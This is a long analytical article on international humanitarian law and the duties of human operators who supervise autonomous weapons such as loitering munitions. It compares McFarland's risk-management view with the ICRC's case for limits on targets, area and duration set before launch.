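# Human Operators on the Loop: Watching for Signs That an Autonomous Weapon Is About to Attack Unlawfully

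## The operator on the loop and the duty to stop an unlawful attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Armed forces already use such weapons, often to shoot down incoming missiles, and they usually assign an operator to watch the weapon and stop it if something goes wrong. This supervising operator is "on the loop", meaning that they can pause, redirect or cancel an attack, or deactivate the weapon, but do not approve each strike.

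How useful that power is depends on what the operator can see. An operator watching a single gun on a ship may be able to judge each target, but one watching several weapons search a wide area usually cannot, and has to rely on signs that an unlawful strike has become likely. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, has no rule written for this task. Lawyers have to work out the operator's duties from the general rules on attacks, and they disagree about whether the arrangement is lawful and whether it is enough.

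### From activation to strike

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, defines autonomous weapons in much the same way. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026, defines them by how the strike comes about. The definition does not require artificial intelligence and includes quite crude devices such as landmines.

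A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to hit. A crew that sends one after air-defence radars chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, then launches it. Activation is the moment after which the munition can select and strike targets by itself. Its sensors then collect readings of heat, shape, movement, sound or radio signals from the ground below, depending on the weapon. Software compares these readings with a target profile, the sensor pattern that triggers a strike. In this example, the profile would be the signature of a certain type of radar. If the readings match and any other conditions in the software are met, the munition dives at the target without a human having to evaluate the readings first. Each instance of selecting a target and applying force to it is called an engagement.

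Richard Moyes's *Target profiles* (2019), written for the British non-profit Article 36, reduces the sequence to sensor, analysis and force. Moyes contrasts this with artillery, where gunners apply force to a "where and when" that a commander believes to contain the enemy. An autonomous weapon applies force to a "what", and the place and time depend on what its sensors detect. Its users therefore do not choose the particular object that triggers a strike and, as the ICRC points out, probably will not know in advance which object it will be.

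A target profile also never matches the intended target exactly. A common kind of anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, whether a soldier or a child. In another of Moyes's examples, a profile built on engine heat covers civilian cars as well as the armoured vehicles that the commander has in mind. Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose signatures fall slightly outside it. A weapon can therefore work exactly as its makers intended and still carry out an unlawful strike, such as hitting a farmer's lorry.

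Governments have settled on a broad description of autonomous weapons. A group of governmental experts meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. On 4 September 2026 the group's chair explained, according to a United Nations transcript, that its working characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers built it for. On that reading, a weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is still autonomous when someone is watching it. The description is not part of a treaty. Talks in November ended without a mandate to negotiate one and will continue until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

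### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon can strike without approval, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no supervisor can stop a strike.

The boundary between "on the loop" and "out of the loop" is the unclear one. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats the difference as one of degree. Its test case is a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop even though a commander can switch it off, partly because it reserves "on the loop" for weapons whose targets a person still selects.

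That usage is narrow, but the entry's practical point also holds under a wider one. Phalanx, the US Navy's close-in gun, and Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-defence system, may both allow for human control, yet no person can follow and react to events nearly as fast as these systems do. Suppose a gun fires three seconds after its radar detects a target, and the operator needs five seconds to look, understand and press the stop button. The operator is formally on the loop, with full power to stop the shot, but can't act in time and so is effectively out of the loop for that engagement.

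The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* that people responsible for a weapon need enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does. An operator who lacks either cannot properly supervise the weapon, even if they are nominally on the loop.

An operator's approval can mean just as little. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation's remark that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any. They also doubt that "autonomy" is a good way to classify weapons, because a weapon's trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility can each be autonomous or not. For example, a precision-guided munition steers itself to a target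 that a person picked, while the Samsung sentry gun, as they describe it, finds targets by itself but does not fire by itself. They prefer to ask how far the machine depends on its operator (direct control), for instance whether the operator can override it, and how far people can trust its performance (indirect control).

The loop labels remain valid despite this criticism if they describe a situation rather than a machine. The same gun may have a human on the loop against a slow drone but out of the loop against a fast missile.

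### Supervised weapons already in service

A close-in weapon system is a ship's last defence, a radar-guided gun that tracks an incoming missile and fires at it. An active protection system does a similar job for a tank. Its sensors detect an approaching rocket, and a launcher fires a countermeasure to destroy or deflect the rocket before it hits. The crew switches on the automatic mode because threats can arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Armed forces have used human-supervised versions of both systems for years, and according to the ICRC, these let the user cancel or suspend an attack when necessary.

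According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with measures such as barriers. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises in real time and can intervene. Landmines are the major exception to this pattern. Because of the harm they did, states first restricted them and then banned anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty that most states have joined.

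These conditions make the operator's job much easier. A warship's crew need not ask whether an incoming anti-ship missile is a civilian object, and there are few bystanders on the open sea. A good record with naval guns would therefore show little about how well operators could supervise an autonomous weapon over a town. The ICRC sees military interest moving away from these conditions, towards swarms, offensive loitering munitions, and a broader range of targets and situations. It adds that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy can hack, spoof and deceive them.

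### What the law requires of an attack

Every strike by an autonomous weapon must follow the same rules as any other attack. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Attackers also may not target fighters who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

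An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank generally qualifies, but many other objects qualify only temporarily. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike, though it may look the same throughout. The status of people is even harder to judge because it can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one who is about to shoulder a rifle and shoot.

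Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker judges this before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable, and there is no formula for it. Destroying a radar beside a market may bring the same military advantage as destroying an identical one in an empty field, but the expected harm to civilians is much greater. An attacker who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which of the two radars it will strike.

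Precautions in attack are the duties to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and stop attacks that prove unlawful. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets them out:

- Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations (paragraph 1).
- Do everything feasible to verify that targets are military objectives (paragraph 2(a)(i)).
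- Choose weapons and tactics so as to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm (2(a)(ii)).
- Refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to be disproportionate (2(a)(iii)).
- Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is no military objective, that it has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be disproportionate (2(b)).
- Give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit (2(c)).
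- Where several objectives offer a similar advantage, pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least (paragraph 3).

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military considerations into account. Constant care is a duty of conduct, which people meet by what they do to reduce risk. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal reference page from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, adds that the duty generally demands more as the risk to civilians rises. Some states have not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC also regards these duties as customary law.

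A supervising operator's central duty is to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be unlawful. This duty depends on what the operator knows, but ignorance is a poor defence. In the ICRC's reading, those responsible must do everything feasible to gather information up to the launch and, as far as they can, during the attack, and instructions issued beforehand are not a sufficient precaution on their own. A contribution to the Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law, IIHL (2021), also treats precautions as a continuous obligation for whoever has the authority and the practical capability to take them. An operator with a working stop control has the capability, but whether they have the authority depends on their orders.

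Lawyers also disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC dates it from activation, so the duty to cancel or suspend the attack would apply the whole time the weapon is searching for a target. If the attack began only when the sensors registered a match, the operator could have only a second or two to suspend it. Not all states accept that the law requires unbroken control. Turkey, which is not party to the Protocol, said at the September session that references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript.

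### Why operators fall back on proxy indicators

To judge a single engagement, an operator would have to know what set off the match, whether it is a military objective at that moment, who is nearby and what its destruction would achieve. This is sometimes possible with one weapon and a clear picture, but hardly ever with eight loitering munitions searching twenty square kilometres at once. Any of the eight may find a match at any moment, and until one does, the operator has no target to examine. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2020), described the general problem: autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between a human decision to use force and its consequences.

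The operator therefore checks whether the conditions that made lawful strikes likely at launch still hold. McFarland similarly describes the responsible person's task as watching for, and responding to, developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of violating international humanitarian law. Because nobody can measure unlawfulness directly, the operator relies on proxy indicators, which are observable signs that an engagement may be unlawful. "Proxy indicator" is not an established legal term.

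Suppose a commander activates the eight munitions over farmland that looked empty on surveillance. Half an hour later, a video feed shows a line of family cars turning onto the road through the area. No munition has selected a target yet, and perhaps none would have struck near the road. But the commander judged the likely civilian harm assuming that no civilians were in the area. That assumption is now false, so the operator pauses the munitions until the cars have gone.

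A warning can also come from inside the weapon. If fog or enemy jamming makes one munition's sensor readings erratic, a profile match is weaker evidence of a real radar than it was at launch, even though nothing on the ground has changed its legal status. A prudent operator would take that munition out of action. The ICRC lists the time of day, the weather and enemy countermeasures among the influences on sensors that users have to understand.

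Both signs can mislead. The cars might have passed unharmed, and the pause may let a lawful target escape. A bus that dropped off its soldiers a minute ago may give no warning at all. How often indicators are right is an empirical question, but the legal debate over the operator's role has proceeded without an answer, and four views dominate it. McFarland treats the law's demand for human intervention as a matter of managing risk, so an operator who watches for rising legal risk and can act on it may keep the weapon's use lawful. The ICRC relies mainly on limits set before launch, on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians, but also wants effective supervision. Other lawyers consider a standby supervisor unnecessary wherever the weapon and the people who launch it can satisfy the rules on attack without one. Those who demand meaningful human control over each individual attack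 can object that a bare power to stop the weapon is too weak. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits Article 36 with bringing that standard to the centre of the debate.

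## The view that watching for rising legal risk can keep a weapon's use lawful

McFarland published this argument in 2022 in the *Journal of Conflict & Security Law*, with funding from an Australian government programme for defence technology. According to Westphal's review, McFarland had already concluded in his 2020 book, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, that IHL "presents no impenetrable barriers" to the continued development and use of autonomous weapons. In the 2022 article, he considers how far a person must still be able to step in once such a weapon is running.

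That question covers only part of what people usually mean by control. Armed forces control weapons broadly by reviewing new models for legality, training crews, writing rules of engagement and vetting targets, and directly when someone assesses a target, aims and pulls a trigger. Autonomous weapons mainly replace the person in direct control, so McFarland limits "human intervention" to direct control, meaning that a person receives information about what the weapon is doing and, if necessary, takes manual control.

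### From duties on people to a task of watching

IHL treaties contain very little about how anyone must control any weapon, and McFarland infers from this that the law sets no fixed degree of intervention. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac likewise found in SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) that IHL gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires.

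The general rules on attacks bind people. Article 57 places most precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and McFarland reads the duty of constant care as extending to those who carry the attack out. These people keep their duties when software takes over the aiming, and to perform them they need both enough information about the attack and enough influence over it. An operator with a clear video feed lacks influence if the radio link is jammed, and one with a working stop button lacks the information to use it properly if the screen has frozen.

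How much information and control a person needs depends on the duties they would normally have in that operation. A commander who chose the search area needs to know whether civilians have entered it, while a technician who only keeps the data link running may not need the video feed or the stop button.

McFarland argues that autonomous weapons change what a person must do to comply with the law. A soldier with a rifle complies by using it in a certain way. With an autonomous weapon, the control system does part of the operator's work, and the responsible person must ensure, as far as possible, that the weapon's actions stay consistent with the state's legal obligations. McFarland therefore treats supervision as risk management, which an operator can do properly without judging each engagement.

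This view assumes that the law lets software pick the target, which is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues report that some states and experts think distinction and proportionality require human value judgements that can't be built into a machine. Others care mainly about effects and would let a machine make the evaluation if the results are lawful. A middle group holds humans solely responsible but would let them rely on machines where that makes unlawful harm less likely. McFarland's reasoning fits the middle group best. Lawyers who think a person must judge every target will reject it, however well the operator watches.

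### How far missiles and mines support the argument

McFarland admits that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of intervention, but he points to military practice in response. Armed forces fire missiles that nobody can steer after launch, and they leave mines unattended on land and at sea for long periods. He argues that if the law allows these weapons, it can hardly require a constant ability to intervene.

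Other lawyers reason in much the same way about missiles. In *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, Sassòli and Quintin (2014) discuss Tomahawk cruise missiles, some of which can take about 100 minutes to reach their targets, long enough for a lot to change on the ground. They conclude that the duty to interrupt an attack must take account of whether the missile's design allows anyone to abort or divert it. They do not treat a missile as unlawful merely because it lacks that feature.

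But the people who fire a cruise missile usually know what they are firing it at. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, retells Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who attacks in bad weather without a good view of the target. The pilot relies on a targeting cell, including a lawyer, that reviewed the target before the flight. Someone who launches a loitering munition knows less about the target and may have to wait much longer for the attack. The Israeli Harpy NG, which searches for radars to attack, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. The acceptance of missiles that no one controls after launch therefore shows that users can do without later control when they know enough beforehand, and users of autonomous weapons often can't count on that.

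Mines are a closer match, since whoever or whatever comes along sets them off. But they are an awkward precedent, because states wrote specific rules for them rather than relying on the general law. Under the 1996 protocol on mines, whether use is indiscriminate depends on the moment of placement, so soldiers have to get the location right before they leave. A 1997 treaty went further and banned anti-personnel mines. Mines could equally be cited as proof that general rules failed to control a weapon that nobody supervises.

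The comparison shows that IHL does not already outlaw every weapon that a person cannot stop. McFarland turns to risk to determine how much supervision a particular autonomous weapon needs, which the comparison does not establish.

### Software faults and runaway failure

Bad intelligence can lead to an unlawful strike with any weapon, but McFarland identifies some sources of risk specific to autonomous ones. Complex control software may behave in ways its users do not foresee. Automated systems also tend to fail in situations their developers did not prepare them for. For example, a munition tested over desert might misread the metal roofs of a market town.

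He also warns of "runaway failure", which can happen if nobody can intervene. A gunner who mistakes a farmer's lorry for a missile launcher may see the wreck and realise the error. But faulty software can repeat the mistake every time it finds a match, and eight munitions running the same software can all make it. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly describe malfunctions that set off a chain of unintended engagements.

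This is probably the best reason to keep a supervising operator even where nobody can assess individual targets. An operator who sees one wrong strike and shuts down the other seven munitions is too late to help the first victims but may save many more people. The operator still needs to see what the weapon has hit and have a communications link to the weapon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an autonomous military system may act where communications are down, and faster than a commander can intervene. By McFarland's own reasoning, an operator in that position no longer has the influence that the duties require, and the commander needs some other assurance that the attack will stay lawful.

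Unforeseen failures also limit risk management. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes critics' objection that some autonomous weapons are too unpredictable for their general use to satisfy the precautions that distinction demands. If a weapon is that unpredictable, watching it will not help much, because the operator would not know which developments raise the risk. Boulanin and colleagues think that using a weapon whose behaviour and effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful anyway. McFarland's argument therefore works only for weapons that their users understand well enough to recognise when the risk is rising.

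### The gap between high risk and apparent unlawfulness

Even with a well-understood weapon, McFarland's operator acts earlier than the wording of the law requires. Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that it is unlawful, while McFarland's operator acts when the risk of unlawfulness has become too high.

Sassòli and Quintin argue that the duty applies only when an attacker becomes "fully aware" during the attack that it is illegal, and that the separate duty to verify targets deals with negligence. The drafting history gives them some support. At the conference that wrote the Protocol, Brazil wanted to replace "if it becomes apparent" with "if they perceive". Other delegates explained that "apparent" meant "evident", and Brazil later said it understood the word to mean becoming aware or realising. Suppose enemy jamming leads an operator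 to put the chance of a munition hitting a civilian lorry at one in three. On Sassòli and Quintin's reading, the operator has no duty to cancel under this provision, because a lawful strike is still more likely.

The text leaves more room for judgements about risk when the concern is civilian harm than when it is a mistaken target. For targets, it has to become apparent that the objective "is not a military one". For incidental harm, it only has to become apparent that the attack "may be expected to cause" too much of it, and an expectation is already a judgement about risk. When the line of family cars drives into the search area, the operator may have to suspend the attack even though the cars might well have passed unharmed, depending on whether the harm now expected is excessive compared with the military advantage. A failing sensor instead raises the chance of hitting the wrong target,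 and the gap in the law mostly concerns that kind of error.

The duty to verify fills part of this gap. A munition with a failing sensor can no longer provide the confirmation that the commander relied on at launch. If the attack begins at activation, one of several starting points that Boulanin and colleagues consider, the operator should check again, and pause the munition if there is no other way to check in time. However, the duty applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, and an operator may have done neither. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations that Jensen quotes, deals with a similar problem. Under the manual, a person who merely executes a cyber attack need only make the checks that are feasible for them, but people outside the planning should still take appropriate steps if they receive information suggesting a problem.

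Armed forces have sometimes ordered crews not to attack when in doubt. Sassòli and Quintin note that aircrews at the start of the Second World War, and again in Vietnam, had instructions to bring their bombs home if they could not positively identify their targets. These instructions show that an air force can fight while requiring crews to hold back even when an attack is not evidently unlawful. They do not prove that the law requires this, since commanders can order more restraint than the law does.

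Constant care is a better fit for McFarland's operator because it governs how people behave while they are still uncertain. It also applies more widely than the duty to cancel. The United States argued in 2019 that activating a weapon might not in itself be an "attack", and on that view Article 57(2)(b) might not apply to a munition that is still searching. Constant care would still apply because it covers all military operations, which the official commentary defines as any activities by armed forces "with a view to combat". The *Tallinn Manual* experts took "constant" to require awareness of the situation throughout an operation. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack*, guidance from a Swedish aid organisation, also warns attackers not to rely only on earlier estimates of harm when circumstances change.

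The duty of constant care is too general to determine whether an operator should stop the weapon, shrink the search area or keep watching for another minute. States also disagree about whether it requires an operator at all. According to Boulanin and colleagues, some read it as an indirect requirement to supervise the weapon and keep the ability to suspend its operation, while others reply that only precautions that are feasible at the time are required.

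Under the Protocol, attackers who doubt whether a person is a civilian must also treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If a munition has singled out a figure in a field and the operator can't tell whether it is a fighter, the presumption gives the operator a reason to call off the strike. But the presumption applies only to doubts about a particular person or object, so it doesn't cover the doubts of an operator who sees eight munitions drifting off their search pattern. The Protocol doesn't specify how strong a doubt must be to trigger the presumption.

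Together, these rules close much of the gap, but they do not create a general duty to cancel an attack whenever the risk is high. McFarland's idea of supervision has a firmer legal basis in the duties of constant care and verification than in Article 57(2)(b). Operators may also stop an attack sooner than the law requires if their orders allow it. Sassòli and Quintin insist that once an attack's unlawfulness becomes apparent, anyone practically able to interrupt it must do so, whatever their rank.

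An operator who pauses an attack may need to reassess its legality before letting the munitions resume. Boulanin and colleagues observe that a new attack presumably requires a fresh legal assessment, whereas a suspended one may not, and that the two can be hard to tell apart, for example after someone changes the target profile. If the operator paused because an assumption had failed, it would make little sense to restart without checking that assumption again.

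### How much risk is too much

McFarland describes an operator who responds to developments that raise the risk "unacceptably", but he offers no measure of what is unacceptable. He acknowledges that it is harder to quantify the necessary capacity for intervention than to show that the law requires it.

It is unclear which risk the operator should measure. Suppose each of the eight munitions has a 2% chance of making an unlawful strike during its flight. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one unlawful strike is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. A commander might accept the first figure and reject the second, though both describe the same operation. A software fault common to all eight would make the chances dependent and could cause several unlawful strikes instead of one. The argument also leaves open what to compare the risk with. A 2% chance of error may look low compared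 with a tired artillery crew's error rate but high compared with not attacking.

Blanchard and colleagues, who cite McFarland among those who treat regulation as risk management, say no shared framework exists for assessing these risks. They sketch one that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood in a grid. In their illustration, a 15% chance of "serious" harm counts as negligible and a 25% chance as high. They also suggest rating a risk higher when the evidence behind the estimate is weak, which would matter a great deal for a weapon that has seen little combat. But they decline to put numbers on the principles of IHL, and would let an international forum of states, armed forces, humanitarian organisations and others decide how much risk is tolerable.

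Their method for setting that level weighs the damage to a legal principle against the interest that the weapon serves, such as national security. This suits proportionality, which also compares harm and advantage, but it suits distinction badly, because no military advantage can justify aiming at civilians. Every attack carries some risk of an honest mistake, though, and the legal test is whether the attackers took feasible precautions. A court would therefore probably ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have let the weapon continue.

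An operator with half a minute to decide can hardly apply that standard. In practice the commander has to turn it into orders before activation, for instance to pause all munitions if any civilian vehicle enters the search area, or to withdraw any munition whose sensor readings become erratic. The operator then watches for those events, and the commander has already made most of the legal judgement about acceptable risk by choosing them.

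## The view that limits set before launch matter most

Like McFarland, the ICRC expects commanders to do much of the legal work before activation. But McFarland would let an operator manage the remaining risk during the flight, while the ICRC wants commanders to remove most of it beforehand by restricting what the weapon can strike, where, for how long and how many times. The ICRC would add supervision to these limits.

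This position is partly a reading of existing law and partly a proposal for a new treaty. The ICRC thinks rigorous legal reviews under today's rules should already lead states to adopt many of these limits, but it acknowledges that states disagree about which limits those rules impose.

### When the attack begins

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" but does not specify when they start or stop. The exact timing hardly matters for a rifle shot, but for a munition that circles for two hours, it determines when the user must have finished the legal checks.

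The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that they can only make them before activation because the weapon then selects targets without them. It also cites the 1996 protocol on mines, which focuses on when mines are placed.

The argument about who makes the assessments is weaker than it looks. Because of how these weapons work, someone must assess the attack before activation, but that doesn't rule out assessing it again afterwards. A supervising operator doesn't choose the targets but can still judge whether conditions have changed while the weapon is in flight, and the ICRC wants operators to be able to do this.

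Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) give a better reason in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, part of a joint project of SIPRI and the ICRC. They argue that activating a weapon directly endangers anything in the search area that fits the target profile, even if the sensors have not detected it yet. They take the idea from a 1982 survey on mines by a society of military lawyers, whose members generally felt that an attack exists once a laid mine directly endangers someone.

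On the rival view, the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target. The idea of direct danger is compatible with this view because, as Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac observe, one could say that the danger becomes direct only at that point. They also mention a possible exception to the activation rule. If a crew switches on a munition at the launcher but it starts searching only when it reaches a distant area, people along the route are in no danger from its sensors, so it would make more sense to date the attack from the start of the search.

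If the attack starts at activation, the operator's duty to cancel or suspend it lasts until the weapon is deactivated, runs out of ammunition or stops looking for targets. This early start creates a problem for the commander, who must make the legal judgement when they know least about what the weapon will hit.

### Judging every possible strike

The ICRC argues that users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. The commander of the eight loitering munitions would have to consider everything in those twenty square kilometres that could match the profile at any point in the flight, and who might be standing next to it. Nobody could do this over a town. The ICRC concludes that the assessment is possible only if strict limits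 keep the number of outcomes small.

The ICRC's most distinctive limit is on targets. It would allow autonomous weapons to strike only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because their status probably won't change between activation and the strike. Other objects become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. A hill may qualify by location, a bridge by purpose if enemy troops are about to cross it, and a hotel by use while soldiers are staying there. The hotel becomes a civilian object again when they leave, and a target profile can't reflect that change.

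It illustrates the difference with a submarine and some trucks. A navy can profile a type of enemy submarine by its sonar signature, shape and direction of travel. A merchant ship is unlikely to match that profile, and the submarine remains a warship for the whole patrol. So when activating the weapon, the commander can be fairly confident that whatever triggers a strike will be a lawful target.

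Suppose enemy soldiers drive ordinary utility trucks. A profile that fits their trucks also fits similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. If forty such trucks cross the area and ten carry soldiers, three quarters of the matches will be civilian, even if the weapon recognises the truck model perfectly. A sharper image would not solve this, because whether a truck is a lawful target depends on who is using it and for what. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The ICRC makes no exception for launches that an operator supervises.

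The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, since a person's status depends on conduct and intentions that sensors cannot reliably detect. Even states disagree about what some signals mean. Belgium and France are among those that read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. In August 2026 the ICRC asked governments to add this ban to their draft text on autonomous weapons, and to restore a provision they had dropped that limited targets to military objectives by nature.

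Restricting the targets doesn't ensure that an attack is proportionate, because a lawful target such as a radar may stand beside a market, so the ICRC also wants limits on area and duration. If a commander cuts the search area from twenty square kilometres to five and the flight from two hours to thirty minutes, and civilian vehicles arrive at a steady rate per square kilometre, the expected number of arrivals during the search falls to a sixteenth. Real traffic is less even, and five square kilometres around a road junction can be busier than twenty of marsh. The ICRC would therefore also confine these weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

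That condition probably does more to protect civilians than all the others, and it also restricts armed forces the most. Warships in open water can often meet it, but an army fighting in or near towns usually cannot, and would have to keep its autonomous weapons out of much of the war.

A limit on the number of strikes stops the weapon from continuing to strike after the reason for the attack has gone. Under the ICRC's reading, a commander may judge the military advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one finite attack, such as an operation to destroy an air-defence system by hitting its radars. Otherwise each strike needs its own military advantage. Destroying the first radar may open a route for aircraft, but destroying the sixth may add very little after the aircraft have passed.

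### Supervision and the choice of weapon

Even a well-planned attack can go wrong if conditions change after activation. The ICRC therefore wants users to be able, "to the maximum extent feasible", to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it if necessary. The operator can also use the limits set before launch to identify which assumptions to watch.

Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC would require an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, and it also wants a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose of the launch. There are precedents. A 1907 convention on naval contact mines required them to become harmless when their users lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single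 target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

A self-destruct mechanism, though, is a poor replacement for an operator. It limits how long the weapon is dangerous, but it can't stop an attack if the weapon has misidentified a target ten minutes into a thirty-minute flight. An unsupervised weapon therefore needs much tighter limits on what it can target and where it can be used.

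The ICRC similarly denies that a technical safeguard, such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse, by itself satisfies the duty to take all feasible precautions. For example, a timer that shuts a munition down after half an hour will still run for the full half hour if a line of family cars appears after five minutes. The commander must still consider other ways to reduce the harm, such as waiting for a quieter time of day or keeping an operator on the data link.

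Users also cannot excuse a missing precaution by saying that the weapon they chose made it impossible. If a weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the ICRC asks whether another available weapon would have allowed intervention. Suppose a commander has two munitions with the same range and warhead, but an operator can abort the strike with only one of them, through a communications link. If either would achieve the military aim, the duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm may require the one with the link. In some cases, the duty may require a weapon that is not autonomous.

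Sassòli and Quintin accept that the duty to interrupt an attack depends on whether the missile's design allows it, which could reward an armed force for buying missiles that nobody can stop. The ICRC closes this gap in the law by looking instead at the commander's earlier choice of missile.

The duty applies only where the alternative is feasible, so a ship's crew need not use a slower gun if the incoming missile would then get through. It also assumes that the ability to intervene would reduce the expected harm, so a commander has no reason to prefer a munition for its abort button if the operator could never press it in time.

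### Combining the limits

Commanders can rarely apply every limit in full. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues worked out how different kinds of control might compensate for one another, partly through a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Their project also tried out fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They sort the controls into limits on the weapon (such as its targets and flight time), limits on its environment (such as exclusion zones and barriers), and human supervision. The combination has to give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where it is used, and enough influence over the weapon for the use of force to reflect the user's judgement and intent.

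They found no single combination of limits and supervision that suits every situation. A ship facing many missiles can't rely on a supervisor, because the engagement happens too fast for a person to intervene, so its crew needs stricter limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings. Supervision of loitering munitions can also fail if an enemy jams the data link. The commander should plan for this, for instance with a narrower target profile and a fail-safe that makes a munition stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its area. Real-time supervision is more important around populated places, where the user can't control who comes and goes. An operator may also be able to watch a munition less closely while it flies to its area than once it starts searching.

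Boulanin, Davison and colleagues consider supervision necessary in "all but the most static and predictable" environments. They would do without it only for weapons that attack objects, and only where the other controls make it sufficiently certain that no protected people or objects are at risk.

Their position on targets is more flexible than the ICRC's later one. They see particular concerns with target profiles that also fit civilian vehicles, unless the user can reliably keep all such vehicles out of the area. Their approach might allow an army to use an autonomous weapon against trucks on an island with only an enemy base on it. The ICRC's proposed treaty rule would forbid this, even though every truck on the island may be a lawful target.

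The flexible approach lets one control compensate for another but doesn't say how much compensation is enough, a weakness similar to the missing threshold in McFarland's argument. A commander who loses the data link can't tell whether to halve the search area or call off the attack. The ICRC's fixed limits are easier to apply and to check, but they rule out some lawful strikes. Compensation also has limits. If civilians are moving through the area and the enemy is jamming the link, hardly any controls remain to make up for the missing ones, and the commander should not launch.

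### Whether the test is too demanding

Judging every possible strike in advance seems to be more than the law requires of anyone else. Artillery commanders do not have to rule out every mishap before they fire. The Protocol requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, but not to guarantee the result. Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters considered stricter wording, under which attackers "shall ensure" that they have identified their targets as military objectives. The United Kingdom objected that this would be an unrealistic absolute obligation, and the conference settled on feasibility instead. The ICRC's demand that users "ensure" the lawfulness of every possible strike comes close to the wording the drafters rejected.

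The ICRC's qualifications answer much of this objection. Users have to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes, and to predict the weapon's effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. On this reading, the ordinary standard applies, but to more outcomes, because the user does not choose the specific target. A gunner who shells one building has to check only that building, while a commander who sends a munition after anything that matches a profile has to consider everything that might match. The commander can shorten that list by narrowing the profile or the area. A strike that nobody could have foreseen would not put the commander in breach, so "ensure" is too strong for what the law now requires.

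States differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, French and Spanish doctrine requires reasonable certainty, while Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. The truck profile fails the test even under Norway's standard, because only ten of the forty trucks carry soldiers.

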